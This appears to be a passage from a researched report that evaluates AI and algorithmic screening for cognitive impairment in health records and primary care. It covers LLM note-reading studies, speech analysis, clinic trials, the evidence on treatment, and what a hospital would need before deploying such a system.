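*A GPT-4o-powered framework for identifying cognitive impairment stages in electronic health records* (Leng, He and colleagues, 2025) is closer in design to the January study. It appeared in the same journal six months earlier, also came from Mass General Brigham, and shares an author, Moura. GPT-4o summarised each patient's notes in chunks, combined the summaries into one, and used that to classify the patient as normal or as having MCI or dementia. An expert physician had already read three years of each patient's records and assigned one of the same three categories.

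GPT-4o correctly identified 260 (91%) of the 286 patients with MCI or dementia. Of those 260, 58 had no dementia-related diagnosis code, so a search of the codes would have missed them.

This figure is so much higher than 62% for several reasons. Leng and colleagues left 188 of their 1,002 patients out of the main analysis because the physician had judged them borderline or couldn't classify them. Of the impaired patients who remained, 78% had dementia, which usually leaves more evidence in a record than a first concern about memory. The researchers also sampled heavily from people who had a dementia code or had visited a relevant specialist, which they acknowledge may have inflated the results. GPT-4o is also much larger than the model in the January study, which probably helped, but the two studies can't show how much.

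The researchers' main result was a weighted kappa of 0.95. *Kappa* measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, with 1 as perfect agreement. In the weighted version they used, confusing "normal" with "dementia" counts four times as much as confusing either with mild cognitive impairment (MCI). Only 62 of the 814 patients had MCI, so errors on that group hardly affect the score. A system that called every MCI patient normal and got everyone else right would also have a weighted kappa of 0.95. GPT-4o did better than that on MCI, as it must have identified at least 36 of the 62, but the score is still a poor measure of how well a system finds early cases, which is the purpose of a screen. When the researchers put the borderline patients back in, kappa fell to 0.91, with the weakest results on those patients. The physicians had also been least sure about MCI.

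GPT-4o also relied too heavily on cognitive test scores when the notes contained them, whereas the January system missed some clinical indicators. Another limitation for screening is that the researchers gave GPT-4o only notes that contained words related to cognition, so the invented blood-pressure note, with its missed refills and mix-up over the rent, might never have reached the model.

There is some evidence that hospitals can use a local model for demanding work of this kind instead of sending notes to a cloud service. *Locally deployed large language model for real‐world lecanemab eligibility pre‐screening* (2026) describes a model that ran on a hospital's own computers and read memory-clinic reports to decide who might qualify for the Alzheimer's drug lecanemab. It agreed with a panel's consensus about as well as individual experts did. But memory-clinic reports are entirely about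 cognition, and the task is harder for a small model when the only evidence is one remark in three years of general notes.

### Tests at a second hospital

Few of these systems have been tested on notes from another institution. In *Automated phenotyping of mild cognitive impairment and Alzheimer’s disease and related dementias*, Wei, Buss and colleagues (2025) did this with an older type of system, a statistical classifier trained on diagnosis codes, prescriptions and the words in notes. When they trained it at Massachusetts General Hospital and tested it at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, which belongs to a different network, it had a sensitivity of 88%, a specificity of 92% and a PPV of 79%. When they trained it at Beth Israel and tested it at Massachusetts General, the figures were 90%, 96% and 91%.

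The classifier probably stayed accurate at a second hospital because its task was easier. Its most informative feature was the word "dementia", followed by the names of dementia drugs such as donepezil, and these mean the same at every hospital. For patients who had a relevant code or prescription, the researchers used only notes written after it first appeared. The classifier was therefore mostly recognising diagnoses that doctors had already made, which is useful for research but less so for screening. It may also have helped that both hospitals are in Boston. A prompt for finding subtle signs depends more on how local doctors write, so it could lose more accuracy at a new hospital.

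The classifier scored notes one visit at a time, and many of its misses were notes by kidney specialists or gynaecologists who barely mentioned a patient's dementia. A system that read the whole record would have had other chances to find it.

Wei and colleagues also estimate that the classifier would be 99.88% accurate among randomly chosen patients, but this figure is almost certainly wrong. They divided patients into four groups by whether they had a relevant code and whether they had a relevant prescription, then multiplied each group's error rate by its share of 1,000 random patients. The four groups cover everyone, so the shares should add up to 100%. They add up to only 1% because Wei and colleagues counted two patients with neither a code nor a prescription instead of 992. Correcting this lowers the estimated accuracy to about 93%.

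There is less evidence on how language models perform at a second site. *Artificial Intelligence for Alzheimer’s Disease Diagnosis* (2026), a review, describes AD-BERT, an early language model that predicts which patients with MCI will develop Alzheimer's disease. Its developers built it on notes from Northwestern Medicine in Chicago and tested it at Weill Cornell Medicine in New York, where it did better than seven other models. Another review, *Generative large language models in the clinical management of Alzheimer’s disease* (2026), found that newer models did better on data from the source used in development than on outside data. Much of that evidence comes from research volunteers, not ordinary patients' notes, but it still gives a reason to expect that the January system's results would be worse at other sites.

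### Predicting Alzheimer's years ahead

*CARE-AD* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used agents for a harder task, predicting from notes who would later be diagnosed with Alzheimer's disease. The records came from the US health service for veterans. A small model first picked out sentences about symptoms and sorted them by type and by the patient's age. Five agents, prompted to act as a primary care doctor, a neurologist, a psychiatrist, a geriatrician and a psychologist, each assessed the resulting history. A sixth combined their assessments into a yes-or-no prediction. All six worked on every patient, whereas Pythia's agents work together only while refining a prompt.

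The test included 1,000 people who were later given a diagnosis and 3,627 similar people with no dementia code. The researchers repeated the test with notes that stopped at different times before the first diagnosis code.

| Notes stop | Sensitivity | Specificity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day before | 73% | 86% | 59% |
| 1 year before | 66% | 79% | 47% |
| 3 years before | 54% | 71% | 34% |
| 5 years before | 46% | 65% | 26% |
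| 10 years before | 38% | 57% | 20% |

CARE-AD's ten-year predictions were no better than guessing. Its sensitivity and specificity added up to 95%, compared with 100% for a coin flip. Of the people it flagged, 20% went on to have Alzheimer's, compared with 22% of everyone in the test. The researchers emphasise that its ten-year accuracy was 53%, while single-model methods had between 26% and 45%, but predicting "no" for every patient would have been 78% accurate.

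Beating the other methods isn't much of an achievement either, because some of them did far worse than chance. A single call to the same model was 26% accurate, so reversing all its answers would have made it 74% accurate. It's unclear why a model would be wrong so consistently. The researchers counted any answer short of a clear "no" as a "yes", which may be part of the reason, but that should have raised sensitivity, which was only 25%.

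The results closer to diagnosis are more believable. A year ahead, CARE-AD found two-thirds of future cases and wrongly flagged about one in five people who stayed free of a diagnosis. The one-day result is probably inflated, though, because in some cases the doctor had made the diagnosis before entering the code. Li and colleagues also tried letting the agents discuss each case, which gave the same accuracy as CARE-AD but took twice as many model calls.

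One advantage of CARE-AD over the January study is that its answers were checked against later diagnoses, which don't depend on how a reviewer interprets the same notes. But dementia can go undiagnosed, so some of the apparent false alarms may have been people who had it. About 98% of the patients were men, and all had at least five years of notes.

AD-CARE, an unrelated agent with a confusingly similar name, uses better evidence. In *AD-CARE*, Hou, Bi and colleagues (2026) gave it whichever cognitive test scores, brain scans, genetic data and laboratory results were available. It was 84.9% accurate across 10,303 cases from six groups, including patients at two Chinese hospitals. However, it would help at a later stage than a screen, when a patient already has some of these results.

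### Listening to the visit

Another approach analyses patients' speech instead of their notes. In June 2026 Joseph Colonel and colleagues published a study in *JAMA Neurology* of recordings of ordinary primary care visits. Dave (2026) reports in *Voice Analysis During Primary Care Visits May Help Detect Undiagnosed Cognitive Impairment* that the researchers used AI models to analyse how patients sounded in 30-second clips of conversation, including their pitch and the timing of their speech. They developed the method with 787 patients in New York and tested it on 179 in Chicago. All were over 55, spoke English and had no record of MCI or dementia.

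The best model, which used OpenAI's speech-recognition system Whisper, had a sensitivity of 68.2%, a specificity of 63.6% and a PPV of 30.4% in Chicago. The published 95% interval for sensitivity, 61.8% to 74.6%, looks too narrow. Judging by the other figures, only about 34 of the Chicago patients were impaired, which would give an interval of roughly 51% to 81%. The researchers may have counted clips instead of patients.

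More than a third of the unimpaired patients got a false alarm. About a fifth of the people in the study were impaired, because the researchers deliberately recruited more of them. Psychiatric News' *Assessing Cognitive Status With Acoustics* (2026) reports that the PPV would fall to 16% in a clinic where 10% of patients were impaired. Per 1,000 patients, that is about 68 correct flags and 330 false ones. At the same prevalence, the January system would raise about 80 flags, 62 of them correct, but the flags would be for concerns a clinician had already recorded.

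Psychiatric News gives the method's accuracy as about 73%. That number appears to be the area under the curve, 0.727, which is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen impaired patient a higher score than a randomly chosen unimpaired one. The model's answers were correct about 65% of the time.

Despite these weak numbers, the speech study can show whether its method detects impairment that doctors missed, which the note-reading studies can't. Every patient took the Montreal Cognitive Assessment, a short test of memory and thinking, so the researchers knew who was impaired whether or not a doctor had noticed. The method could in principle flag someone whose notes contain nothing about memory. Its area under the curve was almost the same in a second city as in New York. However, clinics would need to record visits, and the researchers tested the method only on English speakers.

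A hospital could use both methods, searching notes for concerns that nobody followed up and screening speech for signs of decline in people with no concern on file. No one has yet tested the two together on the same patients. Two other screens, eRADAR and the Passive Digital Marker, calculate risk from routine health records. The next section covers their effect on care.

### The systems side by side

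| Study | Input | Target | Reference standard | Unit of analysis | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January study | Three years of notes | Documented cognitive concern | Clinicians' review of the full record | Patient | Sensitivity 62%, specificity 98% |
| Wang and colleagues | Passages of up to 300 words | Documented cognitive concern | Two annotators, with a neurologist for disagreements | Passage | Sensitivity 95.7%, PPV 93.5%, on an enriched sample |
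| Leng and colleagues | Three years of notes with cognition-related words | Normal, MCI or dementia | Physician's review of the record | Patient | 260 of 286 impaired patients identified; weighted kappa 0.95 |
| Wei and colleagues | Notes, diagnosis codes and prescriptions | Diagnosed MCI or dementia | Neurologist's review of the notes | Visit | Sensitivity 88%, specificity 92%, at a second hospital |
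| Li and colleagues | At least five years of veterans' notes | Future Alzheimer's diagnosis | Later diagnosis codes, at least one from a specialist clinic | Patient | Sensitivity 66%, specificity 79%, one year ahead; no better than chance at ten years |
| Speech study, from Dave | 30-second clips of primary care visits | Undiagnosed cognitive impairment | Montreal Cognitive Assessment | Patient | Sensitivity 68.2%, specificity 63.6%, PPV 30.4%, in a second city |

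## Does flagging patients lead to diagnosis and better care?

A flag helps a patient only if a clinician acts on it, the patient agrees to an assessment, the assessment leads to a correct diagnosis, and the diagnosis improves the patient's care. No one has tested whether the January system's flags lead to any of these steps. Trials of two other automated screens, the Passive Digital Marker and eRADAR, give some idea of what to expect.

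### The Indianapolis trial

The Passive Digital Marker uses machine learning to estimate a patient's risk of dementia. Boustani, Ben Miled and colleagues tested it at nine clinics in low-income neighbourhoods of Indianapolis (*Digital Detection of Dementia in Primary Care*, 2025). The trial included 5,325 patients aged 65 and over who had no diagnosis of dementia or mild cognitive impairment.

The researchers randomly assigned nine clinics to three equal groups. The first group provided usual care. In the second, doctors received an inbox message when the algorithm put a patient's risk above 59%. The message gave the main reasons for the score and recommended referral to a memory clinic. The third group combined these messages with ten multiple-choice questions that patients could answer online in under three minutes. The algorithm also scored patients in the usual-care group, but their doctors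 never saw the results.

| | Usual care | Algorithm alone | Algorithm and questionnaire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,724 | 1,300 | 2,301 |
| Patients at each clinic | 547, 583, 594 | 27, 461, 812 | 470, 700, 1,131 |
| Had a diagnostic assessment | 29.0% | 27.8% | 36.7% |
| New diagnosis within 12 months | 213 (12.4%) | 134 (10.3%) | 355 (15.4%) |
| Adjusted odds ratio for diagnosis (95% interval) | Comparison group | 0.84 (0.63 to 1.11) | 1.31 (1.05 to 1.64) |

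The algorithm's flags alone did not increase diagnoses. The interval runs from a 37% reduction in the odds of diagnosis to an 11% increase, so a small benefit is possible but a large one is unlikely.

With the questionnaire added, 15.4% of patients received a new diagnosis, compared with 12.4% under usual care. That is an increase of about a quarter, or 31 more diagnoses per 1,000 patients. The odds of a diagnosis were 31% higher, and Boustani and colleagues treat odds as rates when they conclude that the incidence rate rose by one-third. The researchers had expected diagnoses in 6% of patients under usual care and 13% with the combined approach, but usual care nearly reached the higher figure.

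The researchers also write that the combined approach took no extra time or effort from the clinical team. That may be true of collecting the data, but about 77 more patients per 1,000 had a diagnostic assessment, and someone had to do that work. Some of these assessments may have had nothing to do with memory, because the count included brain scans and common blood tests that doctors also order for other reasons.

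### Where did the extra diagnoses come from?

Only 476 patients (20.7% of the combined group) completed the questionnaire. The invitation came through the clinics' online patient portal, where only 40% of the health system's older patients had an active account.

The researchers give separate figures for patients with no questionnaire results, which makes it possible to work out how many diagnoses each group received.

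| Patients at the combined clinics | Number | New diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the questionnaire | 476 | 65 (13.7%) |
| Did not complete it | 1,825 | 290 (15.9%) |
| Did not complete it, flagged by the algorithm | 663 | 159 (24.0%) |
| Did not complete it, not flagged | 1,162 | 131 (11.3%) |

Doctors diagnosed a larger share of the patients who had not completed the questionnaire than of those who had. At the usual-care rate, doctors at the combined clinics would have made about 284 diagnoses. They made 71 more, about 65 of them in patients who had given no answers, so the answers can't explain most of the difference.

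Doctors at the combined clinics diagnosed 15.9% of patients who skipped the questionnaire, compared with 10.3% of patients at the algorithm-only clinics, although both groups of doctors had the same flags. Boustani and colleagues suggest that having the questionnaire made doctors trust the algorithm more. The invitation may also have prompted some patients to mention their memory at the visit, even if they never filled in the form. Or the three combined clinics may have been quicker to diagnose dementia regardless of the trial.

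Patients with high scores were more likely to be diagnosed even at the usual-care clinics, where doctors didn't know the scores. The higher diagnosis rate among flagged patients (24.0% against 11.3%) therefore isn't evidence that the flags caused diagnoses. The algorithm can identify people at higher risk, but that alone does not change what doctors do.

### What can nine clinics show?

Because the researchers randomised clinics, not patients, the main comparison is in one sense between three clinics and three others. Six clinics can be split into two groups of three in 20 ways. Even if all three combined clinics had higher diagnosis rates than all three usual-care clinics, a split that extreme in either direction would happen by chance one time in ten. A test that used only the clinics' ranking therefore could not reach the usual 5% significance threshold.

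Boustani and colleagues got a clearer result by analysing individual patients and allowing for differences between clinics, which they found explained less than 1% of the variation in diagnoses. If the true figure were close to 1%, a typical clinic's underlying diagnosis rate would still be two or three percentage points above or below the average, similar to the combined approach's apparent effect of three points. Nine clinics are too few to show whether the real variation was that large or much smaller.

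The published p-value of 0.004 for the combined approach also seems too low. The 95% interval, which is corrected for the small number of clinics, corresponds to a p-value of about 0.025. The evidence against the algorithm alone is weak as well, because two clinics supplied 98% of the patients in that group.

The trial therefore provides some evidence that the combined approach helped, but it doesn't give reason to expect much from the algorithm's flags alone. A trial with dozens of clinics that also accounted for each clinic's earlier diagnosis rate could give a firmer answer.

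The January system most resembles the algorithm-only approach, because it would send doctors flags without asking patients anything. But its flags might work better. The Indianapolis algorithm flagged 36% of the patients without questionnaire results, and doctors may stop paying attention to a warning that appears that often. At 10% prevalence, the January system would flag about 8% of patients. It could also show the doctor the daughter's remark about the bank letters, which may be more persuasive than a risk score.

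### How many flagged patients accept an assessment?

eRADAR, short for the electronic health record Risk of Alzheimer's and Dementia Assessment Rule, calculates risk from details such as age, past strokes, diabetes, and problems with sleep or balance. Barnes, Karliner and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Targeted Dementia Screening of High-Risk Patients in Primary Care*, give preliminary results from trials at Kaiser Permanente Washington and the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF).

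The researchers selected patients aged 65 and over who had no recorded dementia and whose scores were in the top 15%. At UCSF, they used a top 20% cutoff for Black patients so that the screen would be equally sensitive for them. They then randomly assigned primary care doctors to two groups. Patients of doctors in one group received an invitation to a "brain health" visit, while the other doctors' patients received usual care. At the visit, a research staff member tested the patient's thinking, asked about mood and daily tasks, and sent the findings to the patient's doctor.

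| | Kaiser Permanente Washington | UCSF |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk patients in the trial | 3,417 | 1,271 |
| Share of invited patients who completed a visit | 29% | 31% |
| Possible dementia, among those who came | 17% | 21% |
| Possible MCI, among those who came | 32% | 31% |
| Possible impairment, as a share of everyone invited (calculated) | 14% | 16% |

The visits identified possible impairment in about 15 of every 100 people invited. Kaiser Permanente Washington is now building eRADAR into its record system, as Lozano (2026) reports in *Closing the gap in recognizing cognitive impairment*. In that article, the researcher Sascha Dublin says that half of all people with scores in the top 15% have dementia or MCI. The trials showed this only for the roughly 30% of invited people who came in. Those who stayed away could have been healthier or too impaired to respond.

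Assessment completion rates were 52% to 74% lower among older patients than younger ones, and among Black and Asian patients than non-Hispanic White patients. For example, if 35% of one group completed an assessment, only 9% to 17% of the other would. At UCSF, rates were also lower among Spanish speakers, although the team offered visits in Spanish, Mandarin and Cantonese. Selecting more Black patients at UCSF could make the algorithm equally sensitive for them, but would not close the gap in completed assessments. Wang and colleagues also found that doctors record fewer concerns about people from deprived neighbourhoods, which could add to the disparity when a system relies on notes.

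Some patients dropped out of the process after the visit. *Patient and Care Partner Reactions to a Primary Care Brain Health Visit* (Hsu, Greenwood-Hickman and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 38 patients and 19 relatives or other companions, most of them after a visit that had found possible impairment. Few had found the visit distressing, but they often played down the results or blamed something else, and many were reluctant to see their doctor about them. *Patient acceptability of brain health screening in primary care* (Greenwood-Hickman, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 426 attendees. Only 13% of respondents had a referral to their doctor about memory, although about half of all attendees had shown possible impairment. Impaired patients may have been less likely to return the survey. Some respondents also said they did not understand what to do next.

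If the January system's flags had the same results at 10% prevalence, about 24 of the 80 patients flagged per 1,000 would come in, and about 12 of those 24 would show possible impairment. This estimate is rough because patients whose families have already raised a concern may be more willing to come in, while others with a concern on record will already have been assessed.

Refusal is common with ordinary screening too. *Cognitive Impairment in Older Adults* (2020), a review by the US Preventive Services Task Force (USPSTF), a panel that grades preventive services, describes an earlier Indiana trial, IU-CHOICE, in which 66% of the people who screened positive refused a diagnostic assessment. People seem more interested in a diagnosis when surveyed than when actually offered an assessment. In a March 2026 letter to Congress on the National Consumers League (2026) website, Alzheimer's groups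 cited a survey finding that nearly four in five Americans would want to know they had the disease before symptoms became disruptive.

Hsu and colleagues recommend booking the follow-up appointment directly, or doing the test just before a visit the patient has already planned. Some evidence supports using existing visits. Sealy Center on Aging's *Annual wellness visits, cognitive function, and early dementia diagnosis* (2026) describes a study in which clinicians tended to identify MCI sooner in people who had Medicare's annual wellness visit. But people who go to check-ups may also be more likely to report memory problems.

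The preliminary report on the eRADAR trials does not include their main result, a comparison of how many patients in each group were later diagnosed. No final results seem to have appeared by early December 2026.

### Does an earlier diagnosis help?

A diagnosis could help the man at the blood-pressure visit straight away. His doctor might realise that he is forgetting his tablets, and simplify the prescription or ask his daughter to help instead of raising the dose. The doctor could also look for a treatable cause, such as a medicine that affects his thinking. While he is still able to, the man could choose who should manage his money. His family would also know to watch for scams.

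These benefits are plausible, but the Task Force found no trial that clearly demonstrated any of them. IU-CHOICE, with 4,005 patients, was the only trial it found that tested screening itself. After a year, screened and unscreened patients did not differ in quality of life, health care use or advance planning. They also had similar levels of depression and anxiety.

However, IU-CHOICE provided little evidence about the value of an earlier diagnosis, because screening led to few additional diagnoses. According to Boustani and colleagues, 3.4% of screened patients received a new dementia diagnosis, compared with 3.1% of unscreened patients. The researchers were also missing 42% of the quality-of-life data at 12 months.

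Nicole Fowler, who also worked on the Indianapolis trial, and colleagues published a larger set of results on families in *JAMA Internal Medicine* on 20 April 2026. They followed 1,808 patients aged 65 or older, each with the relative most likely to become their caregiver. Patients had no screening, screening alone, or screening with a referral for diagnostic follow-up if needed. Over two years, screening made no significant difference to relatives' quality of life, depression or anxiety, and relatives were no better prepared for caregiving. In Indiana University School of Medicine's *Study sheds new light on impact of Alzheimer’s screening for caregivers* (2026), Fowler called the evidence "reassuring" but said that screening alone is not the same as an early diagnosis that connects families to care.

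The trial is less reassuring about what happens after a positive result. *Dementia Screening Safe For Families, Trial Finds* (Thompson, 2026) reports that only about 5% of patients screened positive. If the three groups were about equal in size and the 5% refers to those who had screening, that is about 60 patients. Because the other 95% of screened families learned that the test had found nothing, the average across everyone would barely have changed even if a positive result had upset half of those who received one. A benefit for those 60 families could be just as hard to detect.

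Fowler expects families to benefit when screening leads to treatment and continuing support, but the evidence on support is mixed. The Task Force combined eight trials and found that care management for people with dementia reduced caregivers' burden by about 4 points on an 88-point scale. The more recent D-CARE trial compared two dementia care programmes with usual care in 2,176 patients and their caregivers. According to UCLA Health's *D-CARE study finds caregiver satisfaction higher with dementia care programs*, the programmes made no difference to patients' behavioural symptoms or caregivers' strain and depression over 18 months, but caregivers felt more confident and satisfied. These trials enrolled people who already had dementia. Someone with a first, mild sign of decline may need less support or benefit more from having time to plan.

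### How much do the new Alzheimer's drugs add?

Lecanemab and donanemab remove amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. Regulators have approved them only for the early stages, which is one reason CLAI wants to find patients sooner.

In April 2026, Nonino, Minozzi and colleagues concluded in *Amyloid-beta-targeting monoclonal antibodies for people with mild cognitive impairment or mild dementia* that these drugs have a trivial effect on cognition after 18 months and at best a small effect on daily functioning. Their review for Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence, covered 17 trials with 20,342 participants (HealthDay, 2026). Other researchers immediately objected. Fifteen of the 17 trials tested drugs that had failed or were no longer on the market (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026).

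The objection is fair, because an average based mostly on failed drugs is a poor guide to the two that doctors now use. But reviews limited to those two also report small effects. *Anti-Amyloid Antibodies in the Treatment of Alzheimer’s Disease*, which summarised 11 earlier reviews in September 2026, reports a mean benefit of 0.485 points on an 18-point scale of dementia severity. Most of the effects on cognitive scales were below or close to the level that researchers consider meaningful to patients.

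The drugs can seem more impressive when their effects are given as percentages. *Machine Learning and Multimodal Biomarker Discovery in Alzheimer’s Disease* reports about 27% less decline with lecanemab over 18 months and about 35% slower decline with donanemab. If a patient would otherwise have worsened by 1.7 points on the 18-point scale, a 27% reduction means worsening by 1.2 points. The two sides largely agree about numbers like these but disagree about whether a half-point benefit is worth having. *Efficacy and safety of lecanemab monoclonal antibody*, for example, treats similarly small differences as evidence that the drug can slow decline.

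Both drugs can cause swelling or bleeding in the brain, so patients need repeated MRI scans. Most of the swelling causes no symptoms, and Applied Clinical Trials noted that the Cochrane review found no increase in deaths or serious adverse events at 18 months. Demir and Karakuş Dilbaz (2026) argue in *Anti-Amyloid Monoclonal Antibodies in Early Alzheimer Disease* that doctors have to weigh the modest benefit against these risks and the burden of monitoring.

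Only some of the patients the January system flagged could take either drug. Both drugs are for people with early Alzheimer's disease and a test confirming amyloid in the brain, and a cognitive concern in a note may instead come from a stroke, depression or a medicine. The drugs strengthen the case for early detection somewhat, but a hospital would need other reasons to justify screening thousands of records.

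### False alarms, distress and workload

Even a correct diagnosis of MCI doesn't show whether a patient will develop dementia. The Task Force cites a review in which 32% of people with MCI developed dementia over five years, and other studies in which between 10% and 40% returned to normal over four to five years. A patient could worry for years about a disease they never develop. They could also receive treatment that doesn't help. In four trials with 1,919 participants, the older dementia drugs donepezil and memantine did not improve cognition in people with MCI. Donepezil and similar drugs can slow the heartbeat and cause fainting or falls.

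Distress seems to be uncommon among people who agree to an assessment. In Greenwood-Hickman and colleagues' survey, more than 90% felt comfortable discussing their brain health and about 11% were upset by the visit. Some of these people worried about their results, while others thought poor hearing had made the test unfair or found the questions about daily life patronising. But most respondents were White and had a college degree, and people who feared the results may have declined the visit. *Dilemmas of early dementia screening among community-dwelling older adults* describes interviews with such people. One said, "I'd rather not know," and some avoided screening because they feared becoming a burden on their children.

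Following up on flags also takes specialists' time. If each of the 80 patients flagged per 1,000 had a three-and-a-half-hour evaluation like the one Moura described, this would take 280 hours, including 63 hours on false alarms. Specialists are already scarce, so people with more obvious symptoms might have to wait longer. Primary care clinicians could reduce this problem by using a brief test to decide who needs the full evaluation. The researchers who screened patients' speech proposed using their own flags this way, according to Psychiatric News.

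### What does the Task Force recommend?

Most US insurers must cover services that the Task Force grades A or B at no charge to patients. In February 2020, as in 2014, the Task Force concluded that there was too little evidence to weigh the benefits of screening older adults for cognitive impairment against the harms. It stressed that this was not a recommendation for or against screening. The 2020 statement was still in effect in early December 2026.

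The panel is working on an update, but progress may be slow. Its plan, *Cognitive Impairment in Older Adults* (USPSTF, 2025), covers the drugs lecanemab and donanemab, legal and financial planning, and effects on families. *The USPSTF Defended Its Purpose. The Fight Is Around It* (AcademyHealth, 2026) reports that on 19 and 20 November 2026 the Task Force held its first meeting on recommendations since March 2025, after a period of cancelled meetings and dismissals. It mentions cervical cancer, alcohol use, perinatal depression and heart disease, but not cognitive screening.

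The update may also leave out most of the evidence on automated flags. Its plan includes only short cognitive tests that patients take, and excludes blood tests, brain scans and patients' own reports of their symptoms. So reviewers would probably exclude the Indianapolis trial, but they might include the eRADAR trial because the patients who came in took a standard cognitive test.

The January system may not count as screening by the Task Force's definition. The recommendation does not apply once a patient, relative or clinician has noticed signs or symptoms. For those patients, the Task Force advises clinicians to stay alert to early signs and assess people as appropriate. A system that finds a forgotten remark about memory in an old note would help doctors follow that advice. This is probably the best argument for the January system, although the patients it flags may not have asked for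 an assessment and could still be harmed by a false alarm.

There is also better evidence that testing patients with cognitive complaints leads doctors to act. Boustani and colleagues describe a trial in the Bronx, New York, in which these patients either took a brief cognitive test or received usual care. The odds that their doctors took further action were 3.4 times as high in the tested group (95% interval 2.3 to 5.1). A new diagnosis, blood test, scan, prescription or referral each counted as action, so the result shows that doctors responded to the test but not that patients benefited.

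## What would a hospital need before using it?

In January 2026 Estiri told TechTarget, "This is not a finished product," and invited others to validate and improve the system. In April the New England Council reported that Mass General Brigham was seeking philanthropic funding to launch a pilot within three to four months, which would have meant a start by about August. No public report seems to confirm that the pilot began or that another hospital has tested the system. In mid-November the Clinical Augmented Intelligence Group's home page featured the January study but no pilot, though the page shows only some of the group's work.

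### Local labels and a local test

Karin Verspoor, a health AI researcher at RMIT University in Australia who was not involved in the study, told Live Science that the data came from a single hospital network, so the AI's accuracy may not carry over to places where doctors document differently. Estiri seems to agree. According to Fierce Healthcare, the AI does not generalise, and each health system has to customise it to its own patients.

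But they suggest different remedies. Verspoor argues that only optimising the system across diverse clinical settings can overcome the limits of the notes it reads. Estiri wants each hospital to run Pythia on its own records. A local prompt can account for a hospital's own shorthand, but a small hospital may have too few labelled patients to avoid overfitting. Hospitals could combine the two by refining a shared prompt on records from several sites and then adjusting it locally.

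The January prompt would be worth testing before the hospital refines a new one, since both require labelled records. When Myles and colleagues refined prompts on one collection of medical texts and tried them on a second, most of the gains were larger on the second. The exception was the smallest models, which sometimes did slightly worse than before. Those prompts were for finding errors in a text, which is a different task from finding cognitive concerns, so the result is only a reason to try the January prompt.

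A hospital also can't assume that the system will be as cautious about flagging elsewhere as it was in Boston. In Chuang and colleagues' dental study, Llama 3.1 8B tended to flag too much.

For the final test, the hospital would need to pick patients at random from the group it plans to screen. To estimate a sensitivity of about 62% to within ten percentage points, it would need about 90 patients with a cognitive concern. At 10% prevalence, that means labelling about 900 charts. If each took 20 minutes, the work would take 300 hours, not counting second opinions on difficult cases. The hospital would also need separate records for refinement and must keep them out of the final test.

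Clinicians would have to agree on what counts as a concern before labelling any notes. Once the prompt had passed its test, they could run it on current notes for a few months, at no risk to patients, without showing anyone the flags. They would learn how many flags to expect and how often the software fails on missing or badly formatted notes.

### The workload for 10,000 patients

Suppose a hospital screens 10,000 older patients, 1,000 of whom have a documented concern. The first column of figures below applies the validation rates from Mass General Brigham unchanged. The other two use the low and high ends of the 95% intervals calculated earlier from the estimated patient counts.

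| | Validation rates | Low end of both intervals | High end of both intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 62% | 47% | 75% |
| Specificity | 98% | 92% | 99% |
| Correct flags | 620 | 470 | 750 |
| False flags | 180 | 720 | 90 |
| Total flags | 800 | 1,190 | 840 |
| Missed concerns | 380 | 530 | 250 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 78% | 39% | 89% |

The two rates are unlikely to both be at the same extreme, but results at a hospital with different patients or notes could still fall outside this range.

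At the validation rates, 25 primary care doctors sharing these patients equally would each receive 32 flags, about seven of them false. The system would also miss concerns in about 15 of each doctor's patients. Most of the flags would arrive in the first run, which covers years of old notes, so the hospital might want to release them gradually, for example over 50 weeks at 16 a week across all the doctors.

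Before anyone sees a flag, the hospital could use diagnosis codes, prescriptions and test dates to filter out many patients who already have a diagnosis or a recent cognitive test.

### Who receives the flag?

Another outside researcher, the UCSF health informatician Julia Adler-Milstein, told Live Science that a useful flag has to be accurate, reach the right person on the care team and lead to a clear next step. She said a flag that meets these conditions can easily become part of the clinical workflow.

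The January study addressed only the first condition. The other two depend on the hospital, and the Indianapolis trial suggests they matter, because messages to doctors did not by themselves increase diagnoses there.

A hospital would need staff time to check the system's flags. The system reads notes without adding work for providers, but if checking each flag takes ten minutes, 800 flags would take 133 hours before anyone tests a patient. Moura told TechTarget, "If you ask providers to do extra work, adoption fails." CLAI's suggestion that every visit could become a screening opportunity "without adding a single test or minute" doesn't account for the time spent checking flags.

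For the man at the blood-pressure visit, a workable rule might be to send the flag to a nurse instead of his doctor's inbox. The nurse would read the passages about the refills, the rent and the repeated question, and check that he has had no recent cognitive test. She would phone him and offer a short test at the visit already due in three months. His doctor would hear about the flag once the test was booked. The rule should also cover what happens if he refuses or doesn't answer, and how soon the nurse must act.

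Some health systems already have staff who could do this. *Brain Health Navigators* describes a programme that the Davos Alzheimer's Collaborative, an international initiative, launched in January 2025 at six US pilot sites. Navigators help coordinate care and direct people to the right service. The collaborative had identified this kind of support in earlier projects as vital for access to a diagnosis. A hospital without navigators would need to give someone else the job and fund their time before using the system.

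### Monitoring after launch

The researchers told TechTarget that real-world use of the system would require continued monitoring. Mass General Brigham says that it needs "no human intervention or prompting after deployment", which may be true of running the software.

One reason is that notes change. At the same hospital network, AI tools now record many visits, with the patient's consent, to help write the notes, according to a Mass General Brigham research blog. Such a tool might include a daughter's remark that a hurried doctor would have left out, or leave out that the patient asked the same question twice. Either change could make a prompt refined on older notes less accurate, even if the model stays the same.

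The system's flags can also end up in the notes it later reads. If a doctor writes "AI screen positive for cognitive concern", the system may treat its own earlier answer as new evidence the next year. The hospital would have to exclude such text and stop repeat flags for patients who have already been assessed.

Counting flags is an easy way to notice a sudden failure, but a poor measure of accuracy. In the table above, the total number of flags is 800 at the validation rates and 840 at the high end, although the system at the high end finds 130 more concerns. Following up on flags would show what share are correct, but not how many concerns the system misses.

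To estimate how many concerns the system misses, clinicians have to read the charts of patients it did not flag. At the validation rates, there would be 9,200 of these patients, and about 4% would have a missed concern. A random sample of 500 would include about 21 missed concerns, which is enough to detect a large drop in sensitivity but not a small one. The hospital should also compare results by neighbourhood, language and race, and decide in advance what results would be poor enough to switch the system off. It would need to test the system again after any change to the model or prompt.

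### What local processing protects

The system runs on the hospital's own computers, so no outside AI company receives the notes. This means the hospital doesn't have to rely on a contract to stop a supplier from keeping or leaking patients' data.

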